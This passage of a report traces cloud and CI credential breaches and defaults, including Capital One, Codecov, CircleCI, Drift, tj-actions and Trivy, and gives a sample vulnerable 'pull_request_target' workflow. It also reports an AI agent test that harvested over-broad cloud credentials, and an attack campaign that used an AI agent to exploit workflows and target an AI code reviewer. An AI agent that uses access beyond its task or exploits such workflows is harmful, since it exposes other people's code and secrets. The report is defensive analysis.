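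Datadog's surveys show how much the defaults mattered. In September 2022, nearly three years after the release, 93% of the EC2 servers in its sample did not require version 2, and Datadog blamed the lack of a secure default. The share requiring it rose to 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that it was about half by 2025, with older servers lagging. The surveys cover only Datadog customers, who presumably pay more attention to their servers than most, so the share among all EC2 users may be lower.

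The 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that the average organisation required version 2 on 47% of its servers, but the share across all servers was only 32%. The rate was therefore lower at organisations with many servers, which have the most old software to check before switching anything off.

### Google's default service accounts

According to the senators, Google had protected its metadata service six years before the Capital One breach, but it gave the accounts its servers used a very broad role by default.

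Google Cloud customers group their resources into projects. When a customer first turns on server rental in a project, Google creates a default service account, and new servers run under it unless somebody chooses another. For years Google automatically gave that account the Editor role on the whole project, which let it view, change and delete most of what the project contained. Customers therefore got overly broad permissions without configuring anything, unlike at Capital One, where somebody had to write the overly broad policy.

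A second control, called access scopes, limited this somewhat. By default, the scopes restricted a server's tokens to reading storage, writing logs and a few similar tasks, whatever the account's role allowed. But the tokens could still be used to read storage across the project, and a customer whose program failed could select an option to "allow full access to all Cloud APIs". Any program on the server could then use all of the Editor role's permissions. Jenkins had created much the same temptation by placing a checkbox beside each blocked command.

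Google eventually added a setting that lets an organisation stop the automatic grant, and now strongly recommends it in its documentation. The setting is on by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024. Older organisations have to turn it on themselves, and this does not remove the Editor role from accounts that already have it. An administrator has to find those accounts, work out what the programs running under them need, and replace the role. Google and AWS changed their defaults within months of each other. Like Jenkins in 2016, both protected new users by default and left existing users to make the change themselves.

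A similar default appeared when Google began hosting AI agents. Customers of Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI models, can deploy agents that run under an account Google creates and manages for them. In 2026 researchers at Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a test agent whose code requested that account's credentials from the metadata service. The credentials let the researchers read all the storage buckets in the customer's project, although the agent needed none of them. Google's protection against relayed requests did not prevent this, because the request came from code running inside the agent's own environment.

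The researchers' test shows how much damage attackers could do through the agent if they found a way in. The researchers controlled the agent's code, so the test doesn't show that a stranger could have done the same just by sending the agent a message. In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses, and recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. This is sound advice, but customers have to replace a default to follow it, and the EC2 figures suggest that many will take years to do so.

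Azure Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for hosting AI models, creates long-lived keys with each new resource by default. Datadog found in 2026 that 97% of the organisations using the service had also kept this default.

### Trimming permissions with usage logs

An administrator who inherits hundreds of overly broad roles can't ask every programmer which permissions their program needs, and some of the programmers will have left. Usage logs can be used instead. Cloud providers record most of the requests that each account makes, so the administrator can compare the permissions a role has with the ones it has used over some period, and remove the rest. AWS has a tool that drafts a policy from up to 90 days of a role's activity, and Google's equivalent normally uses the last 90 days to recommend a smaller role. Datadog's 2022 report also mentions Repokid, an open-source tool that removes unused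 permissions from AWS roles.

AWS recommended much the same procedure for retiring version 1 of the metadata service. It gave customers a count of the version 1 requests each server made. If the count stayed at zero while a server launched, started up and did its normal work, the customer could safely turn version 1 off. The check included launch because some software contacts the metadata service only when a server starts, and a customer who watched a running server for a week would miss it. In 2024 AWS added a count of version 1 requests that a server had refused, which helps customers find software they missed using the first count.

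Cloud accounts have a very large number of permissions that could be removed. Microsoft's 2024 report on cloud security found that accounts had used only about 2% of the permissions granted to them in the previous year. This figure partly reflects how policies are written, because it counts every possible action equally and a single asterisk in a policy can grant thousands of actions that nobody considered. But even if the share were ten times higher, most permissions would still be unused.

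Whole credentials also go unused, and those should be the easiest to remove. In 2022 Datadog found that 40% of the AWS user accounts in its sample, many of which belong to programs, had not used their credentials in 90 days. Between 2023 and 2026 the share of such accounts with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% to 30%. Some old keys may still be in use, but the trend suggests that having the logs does not make people remove unused credentials.

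One reason for the delay is that administrators have good reason to distrust the logs, which record what a program did during the period, not what it needs. A job that prepares the annual accounts may run once a year. A program that restores backups might not run for several years, but must work immediately when it does. Ninety days of logs will show the permissions for both as unused. If an administrator removes them, the problem will appear only when the accounts are due or a backup has to be restored. A longer period catches more of these cases but leaves unnecessary permissions in place for longer. Even a long record is a poor guide to what an AI agent will need, because the agent may get a different task tomorrow.

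A policy drafted from logs can also grant too much, because logs include whatever an intruder did. If Capital One had drafted a new policy for its firewall role from the logs of March 2019, the policy would have included permission to list the buckets and copy the card applications, because Thompson had just done both. Somebody still has to review the list and question permissions that don't fit the role, such as a firewall's access to credit card applications.

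## Stolen tokens at build-service providers and the move to short-lived credentials

A company can carefully limit the permissions of its own cloud roles and still lose data because it gave a key to an outside service. Many companies have replaced their own CI servers with a rented service such as Travis CI or CircleCI. The jobs still need access to private code and, if they deploy it, a credential for the company's cloud account. Customers usually created that credential at the cloud provider and pasted a copy into the CI service, which gave it to the job on every run, as GitHub's *OpenID Connect* documentation describes.

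CI providers therefore held keys to thousands of other companies' systems. They could encrypt the keys on disk, but they had to decrypt them whenever a job started, with nobody there to type a password. Jobs usually received their secrets as environment variables, named values that every program in the job can read. Thieves could attack the provider's databases or any one of the programs that customers ran in their jobs, and between 2021 and 2023 they did both.

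### Codecov: one extra line in a shared script

Codecov measures how much of a program's code its tests exercise. In 2021, many customers' CI jobs downloaded a Codecov script called the Bash Uploader and ran it to send in their results. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker found a key for one of the company's Google Cloud service accounts inside a public Docker image, a packaged program that anyone can download and run. Codecov's build process had left the key in an intermediate layer of the image. The image was meant for customers who ran Codecov on their own servers, yet anyone with the key could rewrite the script that everyone else downloaded.

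The attacker added one line, which sent the address of the customer's code repository and all the job's environment variables to an outside server. The altered script was online during 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April 2021, according to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021). A customer discovered the change by computing the script's checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and finding that it differed from the one on GitHub. Codecov conceded that it had never properly documented how to make this check.

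Two weeks later, Codecov told customers to list their CI environment variables and replace any that were sensitive. The uploader needed little more than a coverage report and permission to send it. It could read the cloud keys and publishing tokens only because every program in a job shared one environment. In 2003, Miller and colleagues made a similar complaint about user accounts.

Codecov revoked the stolen key, replaced its other production keys, set up alerts for any change to the script and began moving customers to a signed uploader program. Replacing the keys was hard enough that Codecov built a tool to record when each key was made and who used it. These steps made another altered script less likely, but the new uploader could still read any secrets in a customer's job.

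### Travis CI and builds from strangers

Codecov's attacker had to steal a key first, but in September 2021 Travis CI exposed its customers' secrets by mistake. Anyone can copy, or "fork", a public project and propose a change to the original, called a pull request. The CI service then builds the proposed version to see whether it works, so it may run code that nobody on the project has read. A CI service is therefore supposed to withhold the project's secrets from these builds.

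For about a week, Travis CI gave builds from forks access to tokens they should not have had. Becker (2021) reports in *Travis CI Security Incident* that conda-forge, a community-run collection of software packages, discovered on 9 September that these builds were uploading packages to its channel. According to logs, the uploads had started around 3 September. The flaw had exposed the tokens of about 70 package repositories. The maintainers suspended Travis CI, replaced the tokens of all their package repositories and marked the uploaded packages as broken, though they were "not completely sure" they had found them all. They knew of no attack on the project.

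Travis CI wrote in its bulletin that it had begun patching on 3 September and had found no evidence of misuse. But the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2021-41077*, lists builds from 3 to 10 September as affected, which matches what conda-forge saw. In a post quoted by The Hacker News (2021), Ethereum developer Péter Szilágyi complained that the company had silently fixed the flaw on the 10th, after three days of pressure, without warning users that someone might have stolen their secrets. The bulletin did advise customers to replace their secrets, but only as something everyone should do regularly.

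### GitHub tokens at Heroku and Travis CI

CI services also need permission to read their customers' code. Many obtained it through OAuth, in which a user approves an application and the application receives a token to act for that user. GitHub's OAuth tokens gave much more access than this required. According to GitHub, an application that only needed to read a repository had to request a scope that also let it edit the code and settings, and its token worked on every repository the user could open. The token lasted until the user revoked it, according to older GitHub documentation.

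Heroku, a Salesforce-owned company that runs customers' web applications, kept a database of these tokens. An intruder downloaded it on 7 April 2022. Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* traces the theft to a service account token that the intruder had obtained from an archived private repository of Heroku's source code. Heroku believes the intruder reached that repository through another company's integration, but never confirmed which one.

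GitHub noticed the theft on 12 April, before Heroku did, because the thief had moved on to npm, the JavaScript package registry that GitHub owns. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) describes how the thief used tokens issued to Heroku and Travis CI to list the organisations each user belonged to, chose targets among them, listed their private repositories and copied some of those repositories. The thief stole code from dozens of organisations, and GitHub suspected that the thief was searching it for more credentials.

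The thief used a stolen token from npm's integration with either Heroku or Travis CI to reach npm's private repositories. These contained AWS keys, and the thief used one to enter npm's cloud account. GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) reports that the thief took a backup containing the usernames, email addresses and scrambled passwords of about 100,000 npm users, all dating from 2015, and descriptions of every private package. GitHub found no altered packages.

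Travis CI's *SECURITY BULLETIN* denies that anyone accessed customers' repositories and says the key stolen from Heroku could not have given access to them. GitHub's account is more credible because GitHub could see the requests arriving at its own servers, but the account doesn't distinguish the repositories copied with Travis CI's tokens from those copied with Heroku's.

Heroku revoked all the tokens from its GitHub integration and stopped creating new ones, which left customers unable to use the integration. In mid-May it discovered that the intruder had also copied the database of settings in which customers of its CI product kept secrets. Those customers heard about it on 18 May, almost six weeks after the theft.

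Heroku said it wanted to explore two changes with GitHub. One was to bind each token to a private key, so that a copied token would be useless without the key. The other was to match the permissions of GitHub Apps, a newer kind of integration. These let the owner choose which repositories the service can reach and grant read-only access, and their tokens expire quickly.

### CircleCI: a stolen session and everyone's secrets

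On 16 December 2022, malware infected the laptop of an engineer at CircleCI, and the antivirus software missed it. The company required two-factor login, but the malware copied a session cookie, which works much like a token. A website gives the browser this cookie after a successful login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. With the cookie, the thief could impersonate the engineer from another computer without a password or second factor.

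The engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production systems, which serve customers, so the intruder could generate them too. According to CircleCI, the intruder probably looked around on 19 December, and on 22 December copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys from some of the company's databases. CircleCI had encrypted all of this data on disk, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running process.

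On 29 December, a customer alerted CircleCI to suspicious activity involving a GitHub token. The company confirmed the next day that someone had stolen the token, and on 31 December it began replacing every customer's GitHub OAuth token, before it knew whether anyone else was affected. Replacing them all took a week, even though GitHub raised its limit on automated requests.

By 4 January 2023 the investigators understood how the intruder had got in. CircleCI cut off the engineer's access, then the production access of nearly all its employees, and replaced the production machines that might have been exposed. It alerted customers that evening (California time), 13 days after the theft, and told them to replace every secret they had stored with the company.

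*CircleCI security alert* (Zuber, 2023) gave instructions for each kind of secret, including OAuth tokens, SSH keys, environment variables, secrets shared between projects, and the tokens that connect a customer's own runners. CircleCI revoked the tokens it had issued itself, but it could not revoke a customer's AWS key or database password. Customers had to cancel those at the system that had issued them, because deleting a secret from CircleCI left the thief's copy working. Some customers didn't know what they had stored. CircleCI released a tool for finding secrets, and in March it was still extending the tool to cover projects that customers had deleted from GitHub but not from CircleCI.

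Teams at the UK's Ministry of Justice used CircleCI to deploy programs to a shared hosting platform, and each team had chosen the permissions of its own service accounts. The ministry's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records that some accounts could read every secret in their section of the platform, and that teams had shared accounts between sections. Staff could not tell how far the exposure went, so they decided to replace all the secrets in use on the platform. The repair took four weeks and finished on 1 February. A follow-up task was to use temporary AWS roles instead of keys.

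The newsletter article *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach* (Gergely, 2023) describes a company that shut down all its CI jobs while it replaced secrets, and spent a few days building the rotation system it had lacked. By the time of CircleCI's report, fewer than five customers had told it of intrusions into their other systems. This is weak evidence that the thief did little with the other stolen keys, because CircleCI said it had no way to know how anyone had used the keys elsewhere, and a customer could easily have missed a login that used a valid key.

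CircleCI said that "a security incident is a systems failure" and refused to blame the engineer. The facts it published support this view. The engineer had a legitimate reason to generate production tokens, and the two-factor login had worked as designed. But a single stolen session was enough to obtain production access, and the databases behind it held many credentials that worked until someone revoked them. The engineer's access is also harder to narrow than that of Capital One's firewall role, because the engineer actually used it. Companies can still change how long such access lasts and what someone must do to get it. CircleCI added authentication steps for the few employees who kept production access, and promised to make permissions inside its systems more temporary.

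CircleCI also promised to replace customers' OAuth tokens automatically from time to time, to move from OAuth to GitHub Apps, and to make short-lived cloud credentials easier to adopt. The move to GitHub Apps is only partly complete. CircleCI now recommends its GitHub App, but organisations that began with the OAuth integration can't uninstall it after adding the App. They also can't convert an existing pipeline, so they have to duplicate it under the new integration and then remove the old trigger.

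Customers could also avoid storing secrets with the provider. Gergely recommended services such as Buildkite, whose customers run builds on their own infrastructure and keep the secrets there. This protects them from a theft at the provider, but they have to secure the build machines themselves, which Jenkins users had found difficult.

### A signed statement in place of a stored key

Another remedy keeps the hosted CI service and removes the stored cloud key. GitHub (2021) introduced it that October, six months after Codecov's disclosure, and CircleCI already offered it before its own breach. It uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. Suppose a company called Example Co deploys its online shop from GitHub:

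1. An administrator configures the company's cloud account to accept statements signed by GitHub, and writes a trust rule specifying which jobs may use the deployment role.
2. When the job runs, one of its steps requests a statement. GitHub fills in the details of the job and signs the result with a private key, so any later change would invalidate the signature.
3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider, which verifies the signature and the expiry time and compares the contents with the trust rule.
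4. If they match, the cloud provider issues temporary credentials for the role.

Each item in the statement is a "claim". Here are some of the claims for the invented shop, in the format that repositories created before mid-July 2026 still use by default:

```json
{
  "sub": "repo:example-co/shop:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "repository": "example-co/shop",
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "workflow": "deploy-shop",
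  "event_name": "push",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000300
}
```

The job comes from the "main" branch of the shop's repository, and a workflow (a file that defines the automated jobs) called "deploy-shop" is running because someone pushed new code. The last two numbers are the times, in seconds, when GitHub issued the statement and when it expires. They are five minutes apart, as in GitHub's own sample. The first claim, the subject, combines the most important facts into one string. On Google Cloud, a trust rule for this job could be:

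```text
assertion.sub == 'repo:example-co/shop:ref:refs/heads/main'
```

If a stranger's pull request starts the job, GitHub normally ends the subject with "pull_request" instead of the branch, so the cloud provider refuses the job access. There is also no stored cloud key for the CI service to expose by mistake, the way Travis CI did. But GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that if a job names a deployment environment, such as "production", the subject contains the environment instead of the branch. A company that wants to allow only one branch then has to enforce that separately.

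AWS says its temporary credentials last one hour by default, and customers can set them to last from 15 minutes to 12 hours. Someone who steals a key at a random moment can use it for six months on average if the company replaces it once a year, compared with half an hour for a one-hour credential. CircleCI's customers learned of the 22 December theft 13 days later. Any one-hour credential stolen that day would have expired long before then, and the databases need not have contained any, since each job gets a new one.

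An hour is still enough time for a program to copy a database. The credentials stolen from Capital One were also short-lived, but Thompson could fetch more. Credentials also expire at a set time rather than when the job ends, so a job that finishes in five minutes may leave behind credentials that work for another 55. The CI provider also still holds a signing key, which a thief could use to forge statements for any customer. But the provider can replace that key itself, which is much easier than asking thousands of customers to search for their own secrets.

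### Loose rules and recycled names

GitHub signs statements for every customer's jobs, so a valid signature only proves that a request came from some job on GitHub, and the trust rule has to exclude every job except the intended ones. In July 2023, Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* reported AWS roles whose trust rules failed to do this, and described a misconfiguration at a UK government entity. Some of these roles accepted any GitHub job, so a stranger could have obtained the company's credentials without stealing anything, by opening a GitHub account and running a job.

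AWS began refusing new roles like these on 6 June 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious VS Code extensions, fwd:cloudsec is around the corner, and weaponizing Dependabot*. That was nearly two years after the research and more than three and a half years after GitHub launched the feature. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* explains that the check applies when somebody creates a role or edits its trust rule. Existing roles keep working unchecked, just as AWS had left existing servers on the old metadata service. The check is meant to keep out other organisations, so a rule that admits every repository in a large company would presumably pass. Administrators have been able to write narrower rules since February 2026, when AWS added support for more of the claims that GitHub and CircleCI provide (AWS, 2026).

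A correctly written rule can also become unsafe long afterwards. Until 2026, GitHub built the subject from names alone. If Example Co gave up its GitHub name and a stranger registered it, the stranger could create a repository called "shop" and obtain statements with the old subject. The stranger could then use any cloud role that still trusted that subject. Hardy's compiler had similarly become unsafe because circumstances changed, although nobody had edited the code.

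GitHub (2026) fixed this by adding permanent ID numbers to the subject, which now starts with something like "repo:example-co@1234/shop@5678". Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 use the new format automatically. Owners of all other repositories must opt in and update their cloud rules to match.

BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* describes a flaw that nearly defeated the first version of this fix. GitHub had put a hyphen between the name and the number, but GitHub names can also contain hyphens and digits. Somebody could have registered an account named "example-co-1234", created a repository named "shop-5678" while the old format still applied, and got the same subject as the real company. GitHub switched to the @ sign, which can't appear in a name.

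### Hostile code inside a permitted job

Even a perfect trust rule identifies only the job, and a job usually runs many programs. On GitHub, any step in a permitted job can request a statement. Suppose a company had used OIDC in 2021 but had run Codecov's uploader in the same job that deployed its software. The altered script would have found no permanent cloud key in the environment variables, but with slightly different code it could have requested a statement, exchanged it for cloud credentials and used them immediately. The cloud provider would have accepted the statement because it named the right repository, branch and workflow.

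A company can reduce this risk by splitting the work into two jobs. The first runs the tests and the coverage tool without any cloud access, and the second deploys the result using as few outside programs as possible. The deployment role should be narrow, since malicious code in the second job can still do anything the role allows. The same applies to the token that GitHub gives each job, which GitHub narrowed separately between 2021 and 2026, and to "trusted publishing", in which package registries accept signed statements instead of stored publishing tokens.

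### Salesloft Drift: the same weakness outside CI

OIDC has done little for the many business applications that still connect to one another with OAuth tokens. Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, held tokens to its customers' Salesforce accounts so that it could send information from chats to the customer records kept there. In August 2025 a thief used stolen Drift tokens to export data from hundreds of those accounts over about ten days. Salesloft traced the theft to an earlier break-in at its own GitHub account, from which the intruder had reached Drift's AWS environment and taken the tokens.

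The thief searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys, much as the Heroku thief seems to have searched private code. People had pasted some of these credentials into support requests. Cloudflare, one of several security companies affected, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesforce then disabled its connections to Salesloft's other products. It restored those in September but kept Drift disconnected. That month it also began blocking most users from connecting applications that an administrator had not installed. This rule mainly addressed a separate series of thefts, in which callers had persuaded employees to approve a malicious application. It would not have stopped the Drift thief at companies whose administrators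 had installed Drift. Those companies needed a token with narrower permissions, since a chat tool that records sales enquiries has little need to export years of support requests.

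## GitHub Actions: narrowing the workflow token, 2021 to 2026

A signed statement lets a job into an outside cloud account, but most jobs also need access to the repository they are building. GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, gives each job a separate token for this, named GITHUB_TOKEN. The token expires when the job completes, so nobody has to store or replace it. Jenkins users had spent years asking for an identity like that. For the first few years, however, the token normally also let a job change the code it was only supposed to test.

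### What the token could do

A GitHub workflow contains one or more jobs, and a job is a series of steps that share a runner. A step either runs commands or calls an "action", a reusable program that often comes from another GitHub user. GitHub's marketplace lists more than 30,000 actions, according to *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026). All the steps in a job share its token, so an action that checks spelling has the same access as one that publishes a release in the same job.

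Originally, the workflow token could read and write nearly everything in the repository, including source code, packages and issues. Workflows could also approve pull requests, and Houwing points out that such an approval satisfied a rule requiring somebody to approve each change.

Most of GitHub's competitors were stricter. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, found that GitLab's CI gave jobs no write access to repositories hosted on GitLab by default. Developers who wanted a job to have write access had to set up a key and pass it to the job. In their comparison, only Jenkins was as permissive as GitHub. They argued that a CI system can do most of its work with permission to read the code and write to deployments, and that it shouldn't normally be able to change the code.

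### Running a stranger's code

Public projects receive much of their code as pull requests from forks. When somebody opens one, GitHub's ordinary trigger, "pull_request", runs the workflow file with the pull request's changes included, so a stranger can rewrite the workflow. To limit the risk, GitHub gives the job a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets. The same restriction failed in Travis CI's 2021 accident.

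The restriction also blocked harmless tasks. A workflow can't label incoming pull requests with a read-only token, for example, because labeling requires write access. In 2020 GitHub added a second trigger, "pull_request_target", for these tasks. It uses the workflow file from the project's own repository, where the pull request's author can't edit it, and gives the job access to secrets and a token that can write. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe by default because no code from the fork runs.

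Developers then found another use for it. Suppose a project's tests download a component from a private registry, which requires a key. Under "pull_request" those tests fail for every outside contributor, because the key is missing. Under "pull_request_target" the key is there, but the job tests the project's existing code and ignores the contribution. So somebody adds a line to fetch the contributor's version:

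```yaml
on: pull_request_target

jobs:
  check-contribution:
    runs-on: ubuntu-24.04
    steps:
      - name: Download the contributor's version
        uses: actions/checkout@v5
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
      - run: make test
        env:
          REGISTRY_KEY: ${{ secrets.REGISTRY_KEY }}
```

The line beginning with "ref" downloads the stranger's code. That alone does no harm, but "make test" then runs the test instructions in the downloaded files, which the stranger wrote. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request whose "tests" copy the registry key and push new code to the project. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". It's another confused deputy, since the workflow runs an outsider's instructions with the project's authority.

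Adding a permissions block near the top changes what the token can do:

```yaml
on: pull_request_target

permissions:
  contents: read

# the jobs section stays the same
```

GitHub sets every permission missing from the list to "none", so this token can only read the code. The stranger can no longer push changes to the project. But their code still runs and receives the registry key, because the permissions list applies only to GITHUB_TOKEN. To protect the key, the developer has to go back to "pull_request" and either do without the private component or move the work that needs it into a separate workflow that never runs the stranger's code.

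Other triggers can cause the same problem. A workflow that starts when somebody comments on an issue also has the project's token and secrets, and some projects use this kind of workflow to let maintainers request a test by typing a command. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, write that the maintainers affected by these triggers weren't careless, since "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one". Both work on security for the Python Software Foundation and had helped several of the affected projects recover.

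### A safer default for new projects

In April 2021, GitHub introduced the permissions block, which let developers set each of ten kinds of access to read, write or none, for a whole workflow or a single job. Administrators could also choose whether workflows without the block got read and write access to everything or only permission to read the repository's contents. GitHub kept read and write as the default, although it noted that reading was enough for any workflow that simply downloads and builds code, as much of CI does.

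Very few people seem to have changed it. Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported in August 2022 that 99.8% had write access. They may have collected some of the files before the new setting existed. They also counted any workflow with write access as over-privileged, although some need it, for instance to publish a release. Even so, probably only a tiny fraction of the developers had deliberately chosen write access.

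According to Houwing, GitHub also began letting administrators stop workflows from approving pull requests in 2022, but it still allowed these approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

In February 2023, 22 months after introducing the permissions block, GitHub conceded that the old default was "too permissive" and made the token read-only by default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts. Existing organisations and repositories kept their settings. Because a new repository inside an organisation takes the organisation's setting, a company that joined GitHub in 2019 could create a repository in 2024 and still get the broad token unless an administrator had changed the setting.

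Four months later GitHub released a tool to help the owners of older projects. One part, Monitor, records the requests a workflow makes to GitHub while it runs, then prints the smallest set of permissions that would have allowed them. Another part, Advisor, combines the results of several runs. A developer copies the permissions into the workflow and can then remove the tool.

Basing a workflow token's permissions on observed runs misses permissions needed only by steps that rarely run, just as trimming a cloud role based on its usage logs does. GitHub observed that whether a step runs can depend on whether earlier ones succeeded, which makes it hard to discover every permission the workflow may need.

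### How many workflows still have too much access

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no permissions block in 71.2% of the workflows it covered. The study treats these workflows as having write access to everything, but that is only true where the older default still applies. In a repository with the 2023 default, a workflow without the block gets a read-only token. The figure is therefore a better indication of how many projects rely on GitHub's default than of how many have a dangerous token.

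Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, examined 12,915 jobs from some of the most popular repositories on GitHub and judged 46.3% of them over-privileged. This figure doesn't show that the problem has halved since the 99.8% reported in 2022, because the earlier study counted workflows rather than jobs, used a much broader sample and asked a cruder question. Popular projects also presumably have more people looking after their security than the average repository. The 2025 results suggest only that, several years after the safer setting became available, nearly half the jobs in well-known projects had permissions they didn't need.

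### tj-actions and the moved version tags

In March 2025 an attacker took over tj-actions/changed-files, a small action that lists the files changed. Houwing traces the attack to an earlier compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, which most likely exposed a personal access token belonging to the tj-actions bot. A user creates this kind of token by hand, and it is long-lived and can cover several repositories. A workflow's permissions block does not limit it.

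Most workflows refer to an action by a tag, a label such as "v47" that the action's owner can move to a newer version. The attacker moved many tags to a malicious version, so workflows that had used the action safely for years ran the new code without any change to their own files. The code searched the memory of the runner's main program for credentials and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read on a public repository. Moazen and colleagues give an estimate of 23,000 affected repositories.

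The attacker apparently got in with a personal access token, so a narrower GITHUB_TOKEN would not have prevented the attack. Tighter permissions on the personal access token might not have helped either, because the bot probably needed permission to update its own project. A read-only job token would have reduced what the malicious code could do to an affected repository while the job ran, but it would not have protected the cloud keys, private keys and publishing tokens that the code also found in memory.

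Referring to actions by commit hash would have protected them. A commit hash is a long string that identifies one exact version of an action, and nobody can redirect it. GitHub had long recommended using hashes, but Koishybayev and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of repositories did so. Hashes are unreadable, somebody has to update them, and an action pinned this way may itself call another action by tag. In October 2026, 19 months after the attack, GitHub (2026) released lockfiles, which record the exact version of every action a workflow uses, including actions called by other actions. If a project opts in, its workflows keep their readable tags but run the recorded versions even if somebody moves the tags.

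The attack also exposed a limit of the permissions block, which applies to a whole job and can't give each step different permissions. Moazen and colleagues give an example based on a real project. One job downloads the code, uses changed-files to find the edited documents, and then posts comments about their formatting. Only the last step needs to write to pull requests, but all three can. An attacker who controls changed-files can use that permission to approve their own pull request.

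A developer can put each step in a separate job, but jobs don't share files, and passing data between them is awkward. Moazen and colleagues built Granite, a system that keeps the real token away from the steps. Each step gets a stand-in token, and a controller checks every request to GitHub against that step's permissions before attaching the real one. In their tests, Granite removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it in over-privileged jobs and added about 8% to a step's running time. It requires a project to run its own runners. It also covers only GITHUB_TOKEN, so it would not have kept the cloud keys out of the logs in March 2025.

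Either it or a read-only token would have helped against a different 2026 technique that Moazen and colleagues describe, in which malicious packages used a job's write access to save stolen secrets in the victim's own repository.

### December 2025: vulnerable copies on old branches

Some maintainers fixed a pwn request vulnerability in their workflow but remained exposed, because GitHub used to take the `pull_request_target` workflow from the branch the pull request targeted. If a maintainer fixed the main branch but not an old release branch, an attacker could open a pull request against the old branch, and GitHub would run the unfixed workflow with the project's current secrets.

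Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow file for `pull_request_target` from the repository's default branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* says attackers had exploited outdated workflows on other branches. The same update changed how GitHub decides which branches may use a deployment environment's secrets, and GitHub warned that some existing rules would stop matching. Unlike the 2023 change, the update applied to existing repositories as well as new ones, though probably very few projects wanted the old behaviour.

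### hackerbot-claw and the takeover of Trivy

The largest test of these defences came on 27 and 28 February 2026, when a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked at least eight repositories, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog, in about 37 hours. According to BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418*, the attacker used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to find and exploit vulnerable workflows. At one project, the attacker targeted an AI code reviewer.

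The techniques were old. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, lists pwn requests, altered scripts, and commands hidden in file and branch names. The hidden commands run when a workflow inserts a name into a command without checking it, a flaw that GitHub's security researchers had described for branch names in 2021. In the Akri project, the attacker opened a pull request that added commands to a script, which the project's workflow then ran.

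The worst damage was to Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known vulnerabilities. It was first attacked five hours before the main campaign, from an account named MegaGame10418. The account's owner opened a pull request, pushed the malicious code 44 seconds later and closed the request 17 seconds after that. BoostSecurity thinks the attacker most likely received a personal access token within the next nine minutes. One of Trivy's maintainers said the project's logs pointed to the same person being behind this account and the one used in the main campaign. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged the weakness in Trivy's workflow on 29 November 2025, three months before the first known attack on it.

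Trent (2026) reports in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* that Aqua replaced credentials after the theft but missed some. On 19 March the attackers moved most version tags on two actions that other projects use to run Trivy to malicious versions, much as an attacker had done with changed-files a year earlier. These versions collected credentials from every project that ran them. Fiedler and Larson report that one of these credentials was a publishing token, which led to malicious releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. Trent cites researchers' estimates of hundreds of thousands of exposed credentials, and says the police arrested two people in August.

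A permissions block (for example, "contents: read") would probably not have protected Trivy, because it limits only GITHUB_TOKEN and the stolen credential was a different token. BoostSecurity describes it as a personal access token, and Trent calls it a service-account token with high privileges. Using GITHUB_TOKEN instead would have helped a great deal. GITHUB_TOKEN covers one repository and expires when its job ends, so a copy stolen in February would have been useless in March. The simplest protection was still to keep untrusted code out of workflows with secrets.

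A read-only token would have helped some other victims more. Robinson's advisory lists unauthorised changes to code among the possible results of the campaign and recommends read-only tokens. If a project's workflow had no other secrets, an attacker with a read-only token could have done little more than waste computing time. In April 2026, an attacker exploited a workflow in the elementary-data project that copied the text of comments straight into a command and had a token that could write to the repository. Fiedler and Larson recount that the attacker needed only one comment to add a malicious file and create a release tag. The project's own release process then published the result to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. With a read-only token, the attacker could have run commands but couldn't have changed the code or started the release.

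### From options to enforced limits

In its March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub cited tj-actions and Trivy's action among the reasons for a broader set of changes. It planned to lock the versions of actions, let administrators decide who and what may start a workflow, and tie each secret to particular branches or workflows. Write access to a repository would no longer include permission to manage its secrets. GitHub also planned a firewall for its runners, which until then could send data anywhere on the internet. By July the firewall was in a technical preview that recorded traffic but did not block it.

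The next change, on 18 June 2026, addressed the line that creates most pwn requests. Version 7 of "checkout", the standard action for downloading a repository's code, blocks downloads of a fork's pull request in "pull_request_target" workflows and in some workflows that start after another one finishes. A developer who needs the old behaviour has to add an option called "allow-unsafe-pr-checkout", a name GitHub chose so that reviewers would notice it. This is considerably better than the checkbox that Jenkins offered beside each blocked command.

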